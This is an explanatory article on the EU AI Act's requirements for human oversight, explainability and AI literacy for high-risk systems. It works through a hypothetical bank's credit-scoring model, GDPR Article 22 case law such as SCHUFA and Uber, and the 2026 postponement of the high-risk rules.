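# Human oversight, explainability and public AI literacy as requirements for high-risk AI systems

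## What the three requirements are and how they fit together

Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. Lawmakers have begun to set conditions on the use of systems whose mistakes can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Three of these conditions concern the people who use such a system or live with its results. *Human oversight* means that someone can watch the system and step in. *Explainability* means that someone can find out why it produced a given result. *AI literacy* means that these people know enough about AI to understand what it can do to them. The main law of this kind is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules apply to what it calls high-risk AI systems.

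A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month. An AI model reads each one and recommends accepting or refusing it. The model gets 500 recommendations, or 5%, wrong. In some of these cases it recommends refusing people who would repay, and in the rest it recommends accepting people who would not. Nobody at the bank knows beforehand which recommendations are wrong. Loan officers see the recommendations and can override them.

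The AI Act has a name for most of the parties in this example. Under the definitions in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, the *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Here, the provider is the software company that sold the bank its model. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which is the bank. (A bank that built a model and put it to work under its own name would be both.) The loan officers, whom the bank assigns to monitor the system and intervene, are called *overseers* here for short. The applicants are *affected persons*, a term that Article 3 uses but does not define. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes credit scoring that can cost someone a loan among the high-risk uses, so the bank is deploying a high-risk system.

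### Three definitions

The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists risk management, logging and good data among those requirements. The provider should therefore already have tested and improved the model, and the loan officers are there to catch the 500 mistakes that remain. An officer's decision to disregard or reverse a recommendation is called an *override*.

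Article 3 does not define explainability. The word ordinarily means the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a particular output. The European Commission wants explainability because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage. Different people need different explanations. A loan officer wants to know whether to trust the system's recommendation about a particular applicant, while an applicant who has been refused wants to know what counted against her and whether it is true. A list of the model's forty inputs and their numerical weights might help the officer a little, but it would probably not help the applicant.

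Article 3 of the Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let providers, deployers and affected persons use AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. This definition includes the bank's customers, but the Act's literacy duty covers only staff and others who operate or use AI systems on behalf of a provider or deployer. For everyone else, literacy is a matter of public education. *Helping citizens understand AI*, from the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, presents better AI literacy among citizens as part of the Union's approach to trustworthy AI.

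### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight often distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that runs by itself. The metaphor is vague enough that two readers can disagree about which term fits the same office. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override them.

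In practice, the test is what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose no letter leaves the bank until a loan officer has approved it. If all the officers fall ill, lending stops. Now suppose the letters go out every evening unless an officer has blocked them. If all the officers fall ill, the letters still go out, and every wrong recommendation becomes a wrong decision. On a normal day the two arrangements may look identical, with the same people reading the same screens.

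Requiring a person to sign off on decisions does not guarantee careful review. Baum and Laux note that a compulsory sign-off still counts as being in the loop, however routine it has become. An officer who signs 10,000 letters without reading them is in the loop but lets through all 500 errors they contain.

On-the-loop supervision also depends on timing. An officer who watches the recommendations arrive can stop a particular letter. An auditor who reads the logs every Friday is too late to help that week's applicants, but can have the provider correct the model for later ones. A manager can act in advance, for instance by capping the size of the loans on which the model may make recommendations, and adjust the cap in light of the results. Baum and Laux treat all three as supervision of a running system, though only the officer can intervene for an individual applicant. One person may hold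 several of these roles, such as a loan officer who decides on single applications and is also supposed to notice when the model as a whole goes wrong. Baum and Laux regard this overlap as a problem for the system's designers to solve.

The distinction matters in law because two European rules have different requirements. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux interpret Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a human on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. Having an officer sign every letter might go some way towards satisfying Article 22 but do very little to satisfy Article 14. It may not be enough even for Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's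 Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even if a person is involved later.

### The chain of events on which the law relies

The way the three requirements are supposed to prevent harm, in sequence, is easy to reconstruct, although no single article of the AI Act sets it out. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. People outside the bank or other organisation using the system become involved after the overseers.

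Suppose the model recommends refusing a woman a loan because of a one-year gap in her employment, which she spent on parental leave before returning to the same job. An explanation shows the loan officer that the gap weighed most heavily. The officer has learned that the model cannot distinguish parental leave from unemployment, so the officer checks the file, finds the employer's letter and overrides the recommendation. If the officer misses the mistake, the applicant receives a refusal with reasons, recognises the mistake and objects, because she knows that she can. Explanation and literacy help both the officer and the applicant catch the mistake, and oversight allows the officer to correct it.

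Each link can fail.

The explanation may misdescribe what the model did, or the officer may be unable to follow it. Even an accurate explanation may not help. "Gap in employment" correctly identifies what influenced the model but doesn't reveal that the gap was harmless, a fact recorded in the file. An officer who treats the model's reason as evidence about the applicant will find the refusal more convincing after reading the explanation.

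Noticing the model's mistakes is hard because it is right 19 times out of 20, so an officer who agrees with everything is right 95% of the time and gets little practice in disagreeing. Article 14 explicitly mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form a judgment independently of the system or through it, and the value of a second opinion often depends on that difference. An officer who reads the file before the recommendation is a better check than one who reads the recommendation first, at least if the officer doesn't drop their own opinion after seeing the system's.

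An officer may notice an error and still let it pass because they lack the time or authority to contradict the system. Officers can also add to the bank's mistakes by reversing any of the 9,500 correct recommendations.

In the last link, the applicant has to do the most with the least information. To contest a refusal, an applicant has to suspect that something went wrong, understand the reasons well enough to say what, and know where to complain. Even a perfectly informed public would catch only some of the remaining errors, because people the bank has wrongly accepted, unlike those it has wrongly refused, usually have no motive to object. A borrower who cannot afford the loan may discover the mistake only after missing payments.

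These losses compound, so three steps that each sound reliable can together miss nearly half of the errors. If explanations exposed the problem in 80% of the wrong recommendations, officers noticed it in 80% of those cases, and they acted on 80% of what they noticed, they would correct 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the errors. That is 256 of the 500, and the other 244 would reach applicants. The 80% figure is arbitrary, and real officers will also spot some mistakes from the file alone.

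### Where the requirements came from

The oldest of these ideas is that a machine alone should not decide important things about a person. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of data about, for example, their work performance or creditworthiness. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the right in Article 22. The AI Act leaves all existing rights over solely automated decisions in place, according to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles).

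The idea that an AI system should be built so that people can oversee it entered EU policy through ethics guidelines. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) recounts that the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it to write them. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements, and AI literacy is not one of them. One requirement is human agency and oversight, which an organisation can achieve with a human in the loop, on the loop or "in command", the last meaning control over whether and when to use the system. Another is transparency, which includes explaining decisions in a way that suits the person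 concerned.

*Recital 27*, part of the AI Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the guidelines as "non-binding ethical principles". The Act turned several of these principles into legal duties. The Commission proposed it in 2021. Parliament and Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, reached an informal agreement in December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties were to follow in stages.

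### When the duties apply

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those on oversight. The literacy duty has applied throughout, but the Omnibus softened it from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to supporting its development.

| Duties | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
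| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's reasons, given in the recitals, were that technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were all late. The missing standards matter a good deal for oversight because engineers cannot test whether a system is "effectively overseen", and a standard is supposed to give them criteria they can test. Without one, each provider has to guess what will satisfy a regulator. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Nearly a year later, only a limited number had notified the Commission of their official contact points, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy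 Forum, a think tank.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the high-risk rules begin only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a maximum delay of 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. Parliament and Council dropped the condition and adopted the latest possible dates as fixed deadlines. Companies can now plan around a known date, but the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the deadlines will apply whether or not the standards are ready. The lack of standards that caused the postponement could therefore recur in December 2027, with no built-in way to delay the rules again. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for listed uses.

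In December 2026, then, the literacy duty and the GDPR apply to the bank, but Article 14 does not yet. It may not apply in December 2027 either. Under the transitional rule in the Omnibus, a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service when the new duties start comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank has no such deadline, so it could keep using an unchanged model from before December 2027 indefinitely without having to meet the high-risk rules.

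## Which systems and decisions are covered in the EU

The AI Act's high-risk rules and Article 22 of the GDPR can both apply to the bank's loan decisions. The high-risk rules apply based on the purpose for which the provider sells the system, while Article 22 applies only if no person had a real part in the decision. Placing a loan officer between the model and the applicants therefore changes nothing under the AI Act but may take the bank's decisions out of Article 22.

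### The two routes into the high-risk class

Only AI systems can be high-risk under the AI Act. Article 3 requires that an AI system infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that some automated decision-making software does not meet this definition. For example, if bank staff wrote a fixed rule to reject any applicant earning less than €1,500 a month, the program applying it would probably fall outside the Act, even if it rejected thousands of people without human review.

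The next factor is the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In the draft, the European Commission warns that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its sales material. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties if it changes a product's purpose, as the bank would by using a general-purpose chatbot to rate applicants.

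Article 6(1) of the Act covers products that already come under EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Skadden, uses a lift to explain "safety component". A system that monitors cable wear and shuts the lift down counts because it has a safety function. A system that controls how fast the doors close has a different purpose, but it also counts because a fault could injure someone. A system that only chooses the order in which the lift visits the floors does not count.

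Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including the bank's. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk. In employment, the list includes software that scores CVs for suitability and, as Simon and colleagues report, software that assigns shifts to the workers with the best punctuality records. Allocating office space or lunch breaks is too trivial to qualify.

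Point 5(b) of Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The bank's model does this, so it is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The European Commission draws several boundaries around this use:

- A model that assesses only companies is outside it, even if it checks the owner who backs a company's loan.
- A model that only sets interest rates is outside, but one that combines pricing with a credit assessment is inside.
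- A tool whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is outside.
- A model sold solely for non-essential services, such as holiday loans or premium credit cards, is outside. If the provider sells it for mortgages as well, it is inside.

The last of these is open to challenge because the restriction to essential services comes from the heading of that part of Annex III, and point 5(b) itself contains no exception for holiday loans. A court could decide that anyone whose creditworthiness an AI system evaluates deserves the same protection, whatever the loan is for.

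### The exemption for minor tasks

Because some software plays a part in important decisions without influencing them much, Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions. The conditions are that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A system that detects patterns or deviations must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The exemption does not apply to a system that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product.

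Suppose the bank buys a second tool, which turns scanned loan applications into text and sorts payslips, bank statements and identity documents into separate folders. The European Commission gives a similar tool, which files visa documents, as an example of a narrow procedural task. Such a tool may also mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents or labels some "less useful", because doing so involves assessing what the officer should consider.

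The bank's sorter could also lose its exemption because of its connection to the scoring model. The draft treats several AI components as a single system when together they materially influence a decision about someone, and it treats AI agents that work together the same way. If the sorter also read the applicant's salary from a payslip and passed it to the model, a misread digit could turn an acceptance into a refusal, and the provider would struggle to argue that the sorter was a separate, harmless tool.

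The provider of the scoring model might also try to claim the exemption by arguing that the model only prepares a decision for the loan officer. Under the draft, software counts as preparatory if it shows an official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it makes a specific recommendation about the case.

The rule on profiling leads to the same result. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The scoring model does this when it predicts whether a person will repay, while the sorter handles the same person's data without drawing conclusions about them.

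A system can be high-risk because it profiles the person making a decision rather than the applicant. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for unusual patterns in recruiters' decisions and evaluates the recruiters' own characteristics, which counts as profiling them. A tool that checks officials' completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies can be exempt if it does not evaluate the officials themselves.

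Providers make the first decision about whether their own systems qualify for the exemption, although they also stand to save the most money by exempting borderline cases. They must write down their reasons and register the exempted system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule them, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

### Adding a human does not change the class

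In the draft, the European Commission says that human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because reviewing a system's output doesn't change what the system is for. The bank's model evaluates creditworthiness whether a loan officer reads every file, signs without reading or is absent.

Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption from the high-risk class. If the oversight that Article 14 requires took a system out of that class, a provider could escape the article by complying with it, and would also escape the duties on testing, data and record-keeping. Human involvement can still be evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory. For example, a provider might show that officers assess each application from the original documents and use the system only to find those documents.

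These guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after missing the Act's deadline of 2 February, and took comments until 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but it appears not to have done so by early December. The final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from it.

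### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies whether or not the software counts as AI, so Article 22 could cover the fixed income rule that probably falls outside the AI Act.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

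If the bank let the model refuse applicants by itself, the bank would need one of these exceptions, and a refused applicant could insist that a person review the case. If a loan officer genuinely reviews each application before the decision, Article 22 no longer applies and the applicant loses that right, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. An applicant whose loan officer read the file but missed a mistake may therefore have a weaker claim to a fresh review than one whom the model refused alone.

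This gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process, and it is easiest to add one who doesn't affect the outcome. Courts have had to decide when human involvement is real, and whether an automated decision can already have been made before a person becomes involved.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method. Citing trade secrecy, it would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, and it added that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The woman challenged that refusal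 before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice as C-634/21.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In applying the conditions of Article 22, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and it treated the calculation as automated profiling. It considered the effect on the woman significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

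The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. Had only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender would often have been unable to, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Each company could have sent the woman to the other. (What a company must disclose in such a case was the subject of a later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.)

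The Court of Justice read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it. SCHUFA could therefore continue the scoring only under one of the exceptions. The judges in Wiesbaden had serious doubts that German law validly authorised it, and the Court left that question to them.

The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly". The bank's position also differs somewhat from that of SCHUFA's customers, because the bank runs the model itself and cannot send applicants elsewhere for an explanation. But the Court's point about practical effect still applies. If the officers refuse almost everyone whom the model marks for refusal, an applicant could argue that the model's output had already determined the decision.

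### Uber and Ola: when a reviewer is only symbolic

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The drivers wanted to know how it had decided this, and Uber replied that Article 22 did not apply, because employees in a risk team had looked into the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

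The appeal court treated Uber's deactivations of drivers as solely automated, because Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. It therefore required Uber to explain the deactivations. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to give drivers information about the fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate rides. Those automated assessments were not used to dismiss anyone, but they could affect how much work a driver received.

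After the Uber ruling, a company that relies on human review should expect to have to prove that the review was real. The number of overrides is weak evidence. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, suggests that reviewers should depart from the system's proposals often enough to show that they can. At the bank, however, officers who made no mistakes would override only 500 of the 10,000 recommendations. If the bank's officers overrode 50, at least 450 errors would have passed. That alone would not show that the review was symbolic, because the officers might have read every file carefully and found the model convincing. A court would also need to know how long they spent, what they saw and whether they had the authority to disagree.

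Hennis reports that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to tell them about those decisions. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily suspended accounts for suspected fraud and permanently closed some over low ratings. The authority says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions.

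Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, argues that Article 22 does not follow the AI Act's division between provider and deployer, and that the duty falls on whichever organisation decides about the person. That is right for a bank that buys a model and runs it. But after SCHUFA, a supplier that calculates the decisive scores itself can also count as making the decision.

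### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 of the GDPR in a bill separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. The new wording would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

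The second change concerns the word "necessary". A loan officer can always assess an application by hand, so on a strict reading, automation is never necessary for a loan contract and the exception is nearly useless to lenders. Business groups welcomed the proposal as a clarification. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention after a refusal, and banks that could lawfully automate decisions would have less reason to pay staff to sign letters without reading them.

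Opponents think the rule is meant to be read strictly. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making. If an organisation can call an automated decision "necessary" without considering whether a person could make it, the requirement restricts very little, and applicants have to catch mistakes themselves, though many will not suspect one. The disagreement is largely over whether a review that people must request can replace one that happens before the refusal. Once they apply, the AI Act's oversight duties would limit the harm from high-risk systems, but they would not cover a fixed rule like the bank's income threshold.

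According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council appeared to have dropped the change from its first compromise draft. The Council later agreed its negotiating position, on 21 October 2026. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position and that Parliament expects to have its own in February 2027. The two can begin negotiating only then, and the present Article 22 remains in force until they agree on a change.

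## Oversight duties of providers and deployers

Once the high-risk rules apply, a loan officer at the bank must be able to do more than sign letters. The AI Act divides responsibility for this between the system's provider, under Articles 13 and 14, and the bank as deployer, under Article 26. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The bank would struggle to make up for a design that didn't allow this. For example, training the officers would achieve little if the software sent refusal letters by itself and offered no way to intercept them.

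### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". At the bank, most of them depend on what the officers see and can click on when they handle an application.

Officers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies. The screen could show that 5% of the recommendations are wrong and that the model cannot distinguish parental leave from unemployment. Monitoring requires looking at many files together, because some faults are hard to notice in a single file. For example, a software update might make the model treat yearly salaries as income for several years. An officer might notice and correct one or two odd refusals, but a chart of daily refusals would show a jump the same afternoon.

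They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might show officers a reminder, each time they open a file, that people tend to accept a machine's recommendations too readily. On a literal reading of this requirement, the provider need not do much more.

Outputs can be hard to interpret correctly. If the screen shows "0.31", the officer has to know whether that is the applicant's chance of repaying or of defaulting. Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example but does not prescribe any. A clear label, the cut-off for a refusal and the inputs that most affected the score would help the officer considerably.

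Officers must be free, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For the applicant who took parental leave, officers need a control that changes the refusal to an acceptance before the letter goes out, and a way to withdraw the letter if the mistake is found the next day. A provider weakens this power if it lets officers agree with the system in one click but requires a written justification and a manager's signature to disagree, because officers will learn to agree.

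The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it ends up "in a safe state". For the bank, a safe state might be a queue in which applications wait for an officer. It would not be safe for the software to refuse every waiting applicant when someone pressed the button. The safe state is less obvious for an insulin pump, since cutting off the insulin can harm the patient.

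### How the provider and the bank divide the work

Under Article 14(3), the provider can ensure oversight by building measures into the system, identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

| Task | Who | Article | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in controls where technically feasible | Provider | 14(3)(a) | Override and stop buttons |
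| Identify measures for the deployer | Provider | 14(3)(b) | A daily limit on files per officer |
| Write the instructions for use | Provider | 13 | Error rate, weak spots, how to read the score |
| Follow the instructions | Deployer | 26(1) | Apply the provider's measures |
| Assign suitable overseers | Deployer | 26(2) | Trained officers who may overrule the model |
| Monitor, report risks and suspend use | Deployer | 26(5) | Watch refusals and complaints |
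| Keep the system's logs | Deployer | 26(6) | At least six months |

The bank relies heavily on the instructions for use, because they are how it learns what the provider knows about the system. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 13*, they must give the system's tested level of accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and the oversight measures. Some other items are qualified, such as performance for specific groups of people, which the provider must report only "when appropriate". An overall error rate of 5% could hide a rate of 12% among applicants with career breaks, and an officer who knew that would read those files more carefully.

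A provider that builds a high-risk AI system on another company's general-purpose model may lack technical details about that model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked on a hypothetical recruitment system of this kind with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They argue that if the other company withholds these details, the provider has trouble showing that it complies, and the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully.

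In the European Commission's online text of *Article 26*, the deployer's main oversight duty is a single sentence requiring it to choose overseers who are competent and trained, and to give them the authority to act and "the necessary support". The training requirement overlaps with the separate duty on staff literacy. Support presumably includes time. If the provider recommends that each officer handle at most 60 files a day, or one every eight minutes, a bank with 10,000 applications a month needs eight officers, and having only four would leave about four minutes per file.

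It is unclear whether the bank would have to respect such a limit. It must use the system according to the instructions, but Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The bank could argue that staffing is for it to decide, while the provider could answer that it assumed eight minutes when it assessed the system.

Article 26 also leaves open whether a system's users should be the ones who oversee it. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers judges who review each output of a decision support system and are also responsible for its oversight. Judges have more authority than most users to disagree with a system, but a judge who sees only their own cases, like a loan officer who sees only their own files, cannot easily notice that the system treats one group worse than another. The bank would probably need someone else to compare outcomes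 for different groups across all its loan files.

If the bank has reason to think the model may pose a risk even when officers use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Financial institutions fulfil their monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. This concession spares them a second set of procedures, but it makes their monitoring only as good as their existing controls. It does not apply to the choice of overseers.

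### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a football stadium used such a system to look for banned fans, it could not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately verified and confirmed it.

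The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more errors when they judge independently. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the figure stays close to one in ten. Full independence is unlikely even when reviewers work separately, since a stranger who closely resembles a banned fan may fool both.

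The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This can be practical, as a small border post may have only one guard on duty at night. But in these settings a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 26 keeps a partial safeguard for police who identify people after the event, for example from recorded footage. They may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone, so at least one person has to remain involved.

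### Who checks the system before it goes on sale

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that it meets the requirements, and add the CE marking (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) explains that the assessment is done either by the provider, through internal control, or by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state.

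Under Article 43, providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance through internal control, as do providers in every other Annex III area except biometrics. The company that sold the bank its model will therefore judge for itself whether loan officers can oversee the model effectively. A biometric system needs assessment by a notified body unless its provider has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. AI in regulated products generally goes through the assessment procedure that already applies to the product.

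The checks that company would run are less settled. Buscemi and colleagues translated the Act's requirements into concrete checks and sorted them into controls, which concern procedures and documents, and tests, which measure behavior. Their robustness checks include stress tests and simulated attacks. Their seven checks for human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that logs record what happened, are all controls, so a bank could pass them even if its officers agreed with every recommendation.

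*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) extracted 87 separate requirements from Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which four raters then classified. Most of the requirements prescribed procedures or documents, and only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. With a checklist, an assessor would confirm that the bank's screen has an override button. In an empirical evaluation, the assessor would give officers files with wrong recommendations and count how many they corrected. The Act does not specify which method is needed to show that oversight is effective.

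### The draft standard on human oversight

Harmonised standards are meant to settle such questions. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't has to show in some other way that it meets those requirements.

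*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the two bodies in charge of standardisation, announced the first standard in July, and Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited it on 14 October. That standard covers quality management, or how a provider runs its organisation. Another standard, still a draft, covers whether an officer can oversee a model.

That draft has changed its number, which makes older guidance confusing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the working version of January 2026, prEN 18229-1, as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. The drafters have since split it. Part 1 now covers only logging, as the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, and human oversight has moved to prEN 18229-3. The German standards body published Part 3 for comment on 7 August 2026,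 closed the consultation on 7 October, and still listed the text as a draft in mid-November.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more concrete than Article 14. It separates continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the fact. It lists clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, systems too fast for real-time intervention, and limits on residual risk when a provider relies on the deployer's measures. For remote biometric identification, it includes mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other. It also follows a clause on awareness of automation bias with one on testing for it. If the final version sets a result that the test must reach, it will supply the performance level that the Act lacks.

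The standard could still arrive in time. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC have allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote, with completion planned for the end of 2026. The Commission took about two and a half months to cite the quality management standard after its announcement. If the vote is positive and the Commission has no objections, a similar interval would leave providers several months before December 2027.

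Outsiders have had little chance to influence the text. Nannini and colleagues note that the working drafts were confidential, and DIN sells the consultation version from €105.20. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness after a complaint about which experts sit on the drafting committee. The complainant had also requested the experts' affiliations, according to the European Ombudsman. Both requests are reasonable, since these experts will determine what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

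### The Spanish regulator's guide

Until a standard is ready, providers can use national guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, where companies and authorities try out compliance together.

Its most distinctive idea is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether overseers notice. At the bank, the model might recommend a large loan to an applicant whose income plainly could not support it. AESIA would confine this to test environments, because a deliberate error in a real case could lead to a wrong decision. A drawback is that officers who know they are in a test may check more carefully than they normally would.

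AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when the volume is large. It is wary of a human on the loop, which seems to contradict Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14. They disagree partly because they define "on the loop" differently. AESIA means a person who reverses an action after the system has carried it out, while Baum and Laux also include an officer who can block a letter before it is sent.

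The guide also recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision. Without both records, the bank could not count its overrides. But AESIA's list of 32 documents and manuals that providers and deployers might prepare does not include a record of how overseers performed in the forced-error tests.

### Supervision and fines

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the high-risk rules. For a bank's lending model, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor. Authorities have been enforcing other parts of the Act since 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), but they cannot yet act on Articles 13, 14 and 26. Once they can, they will have the power to demand documents, order corrections and have a system withdrawn from the market.

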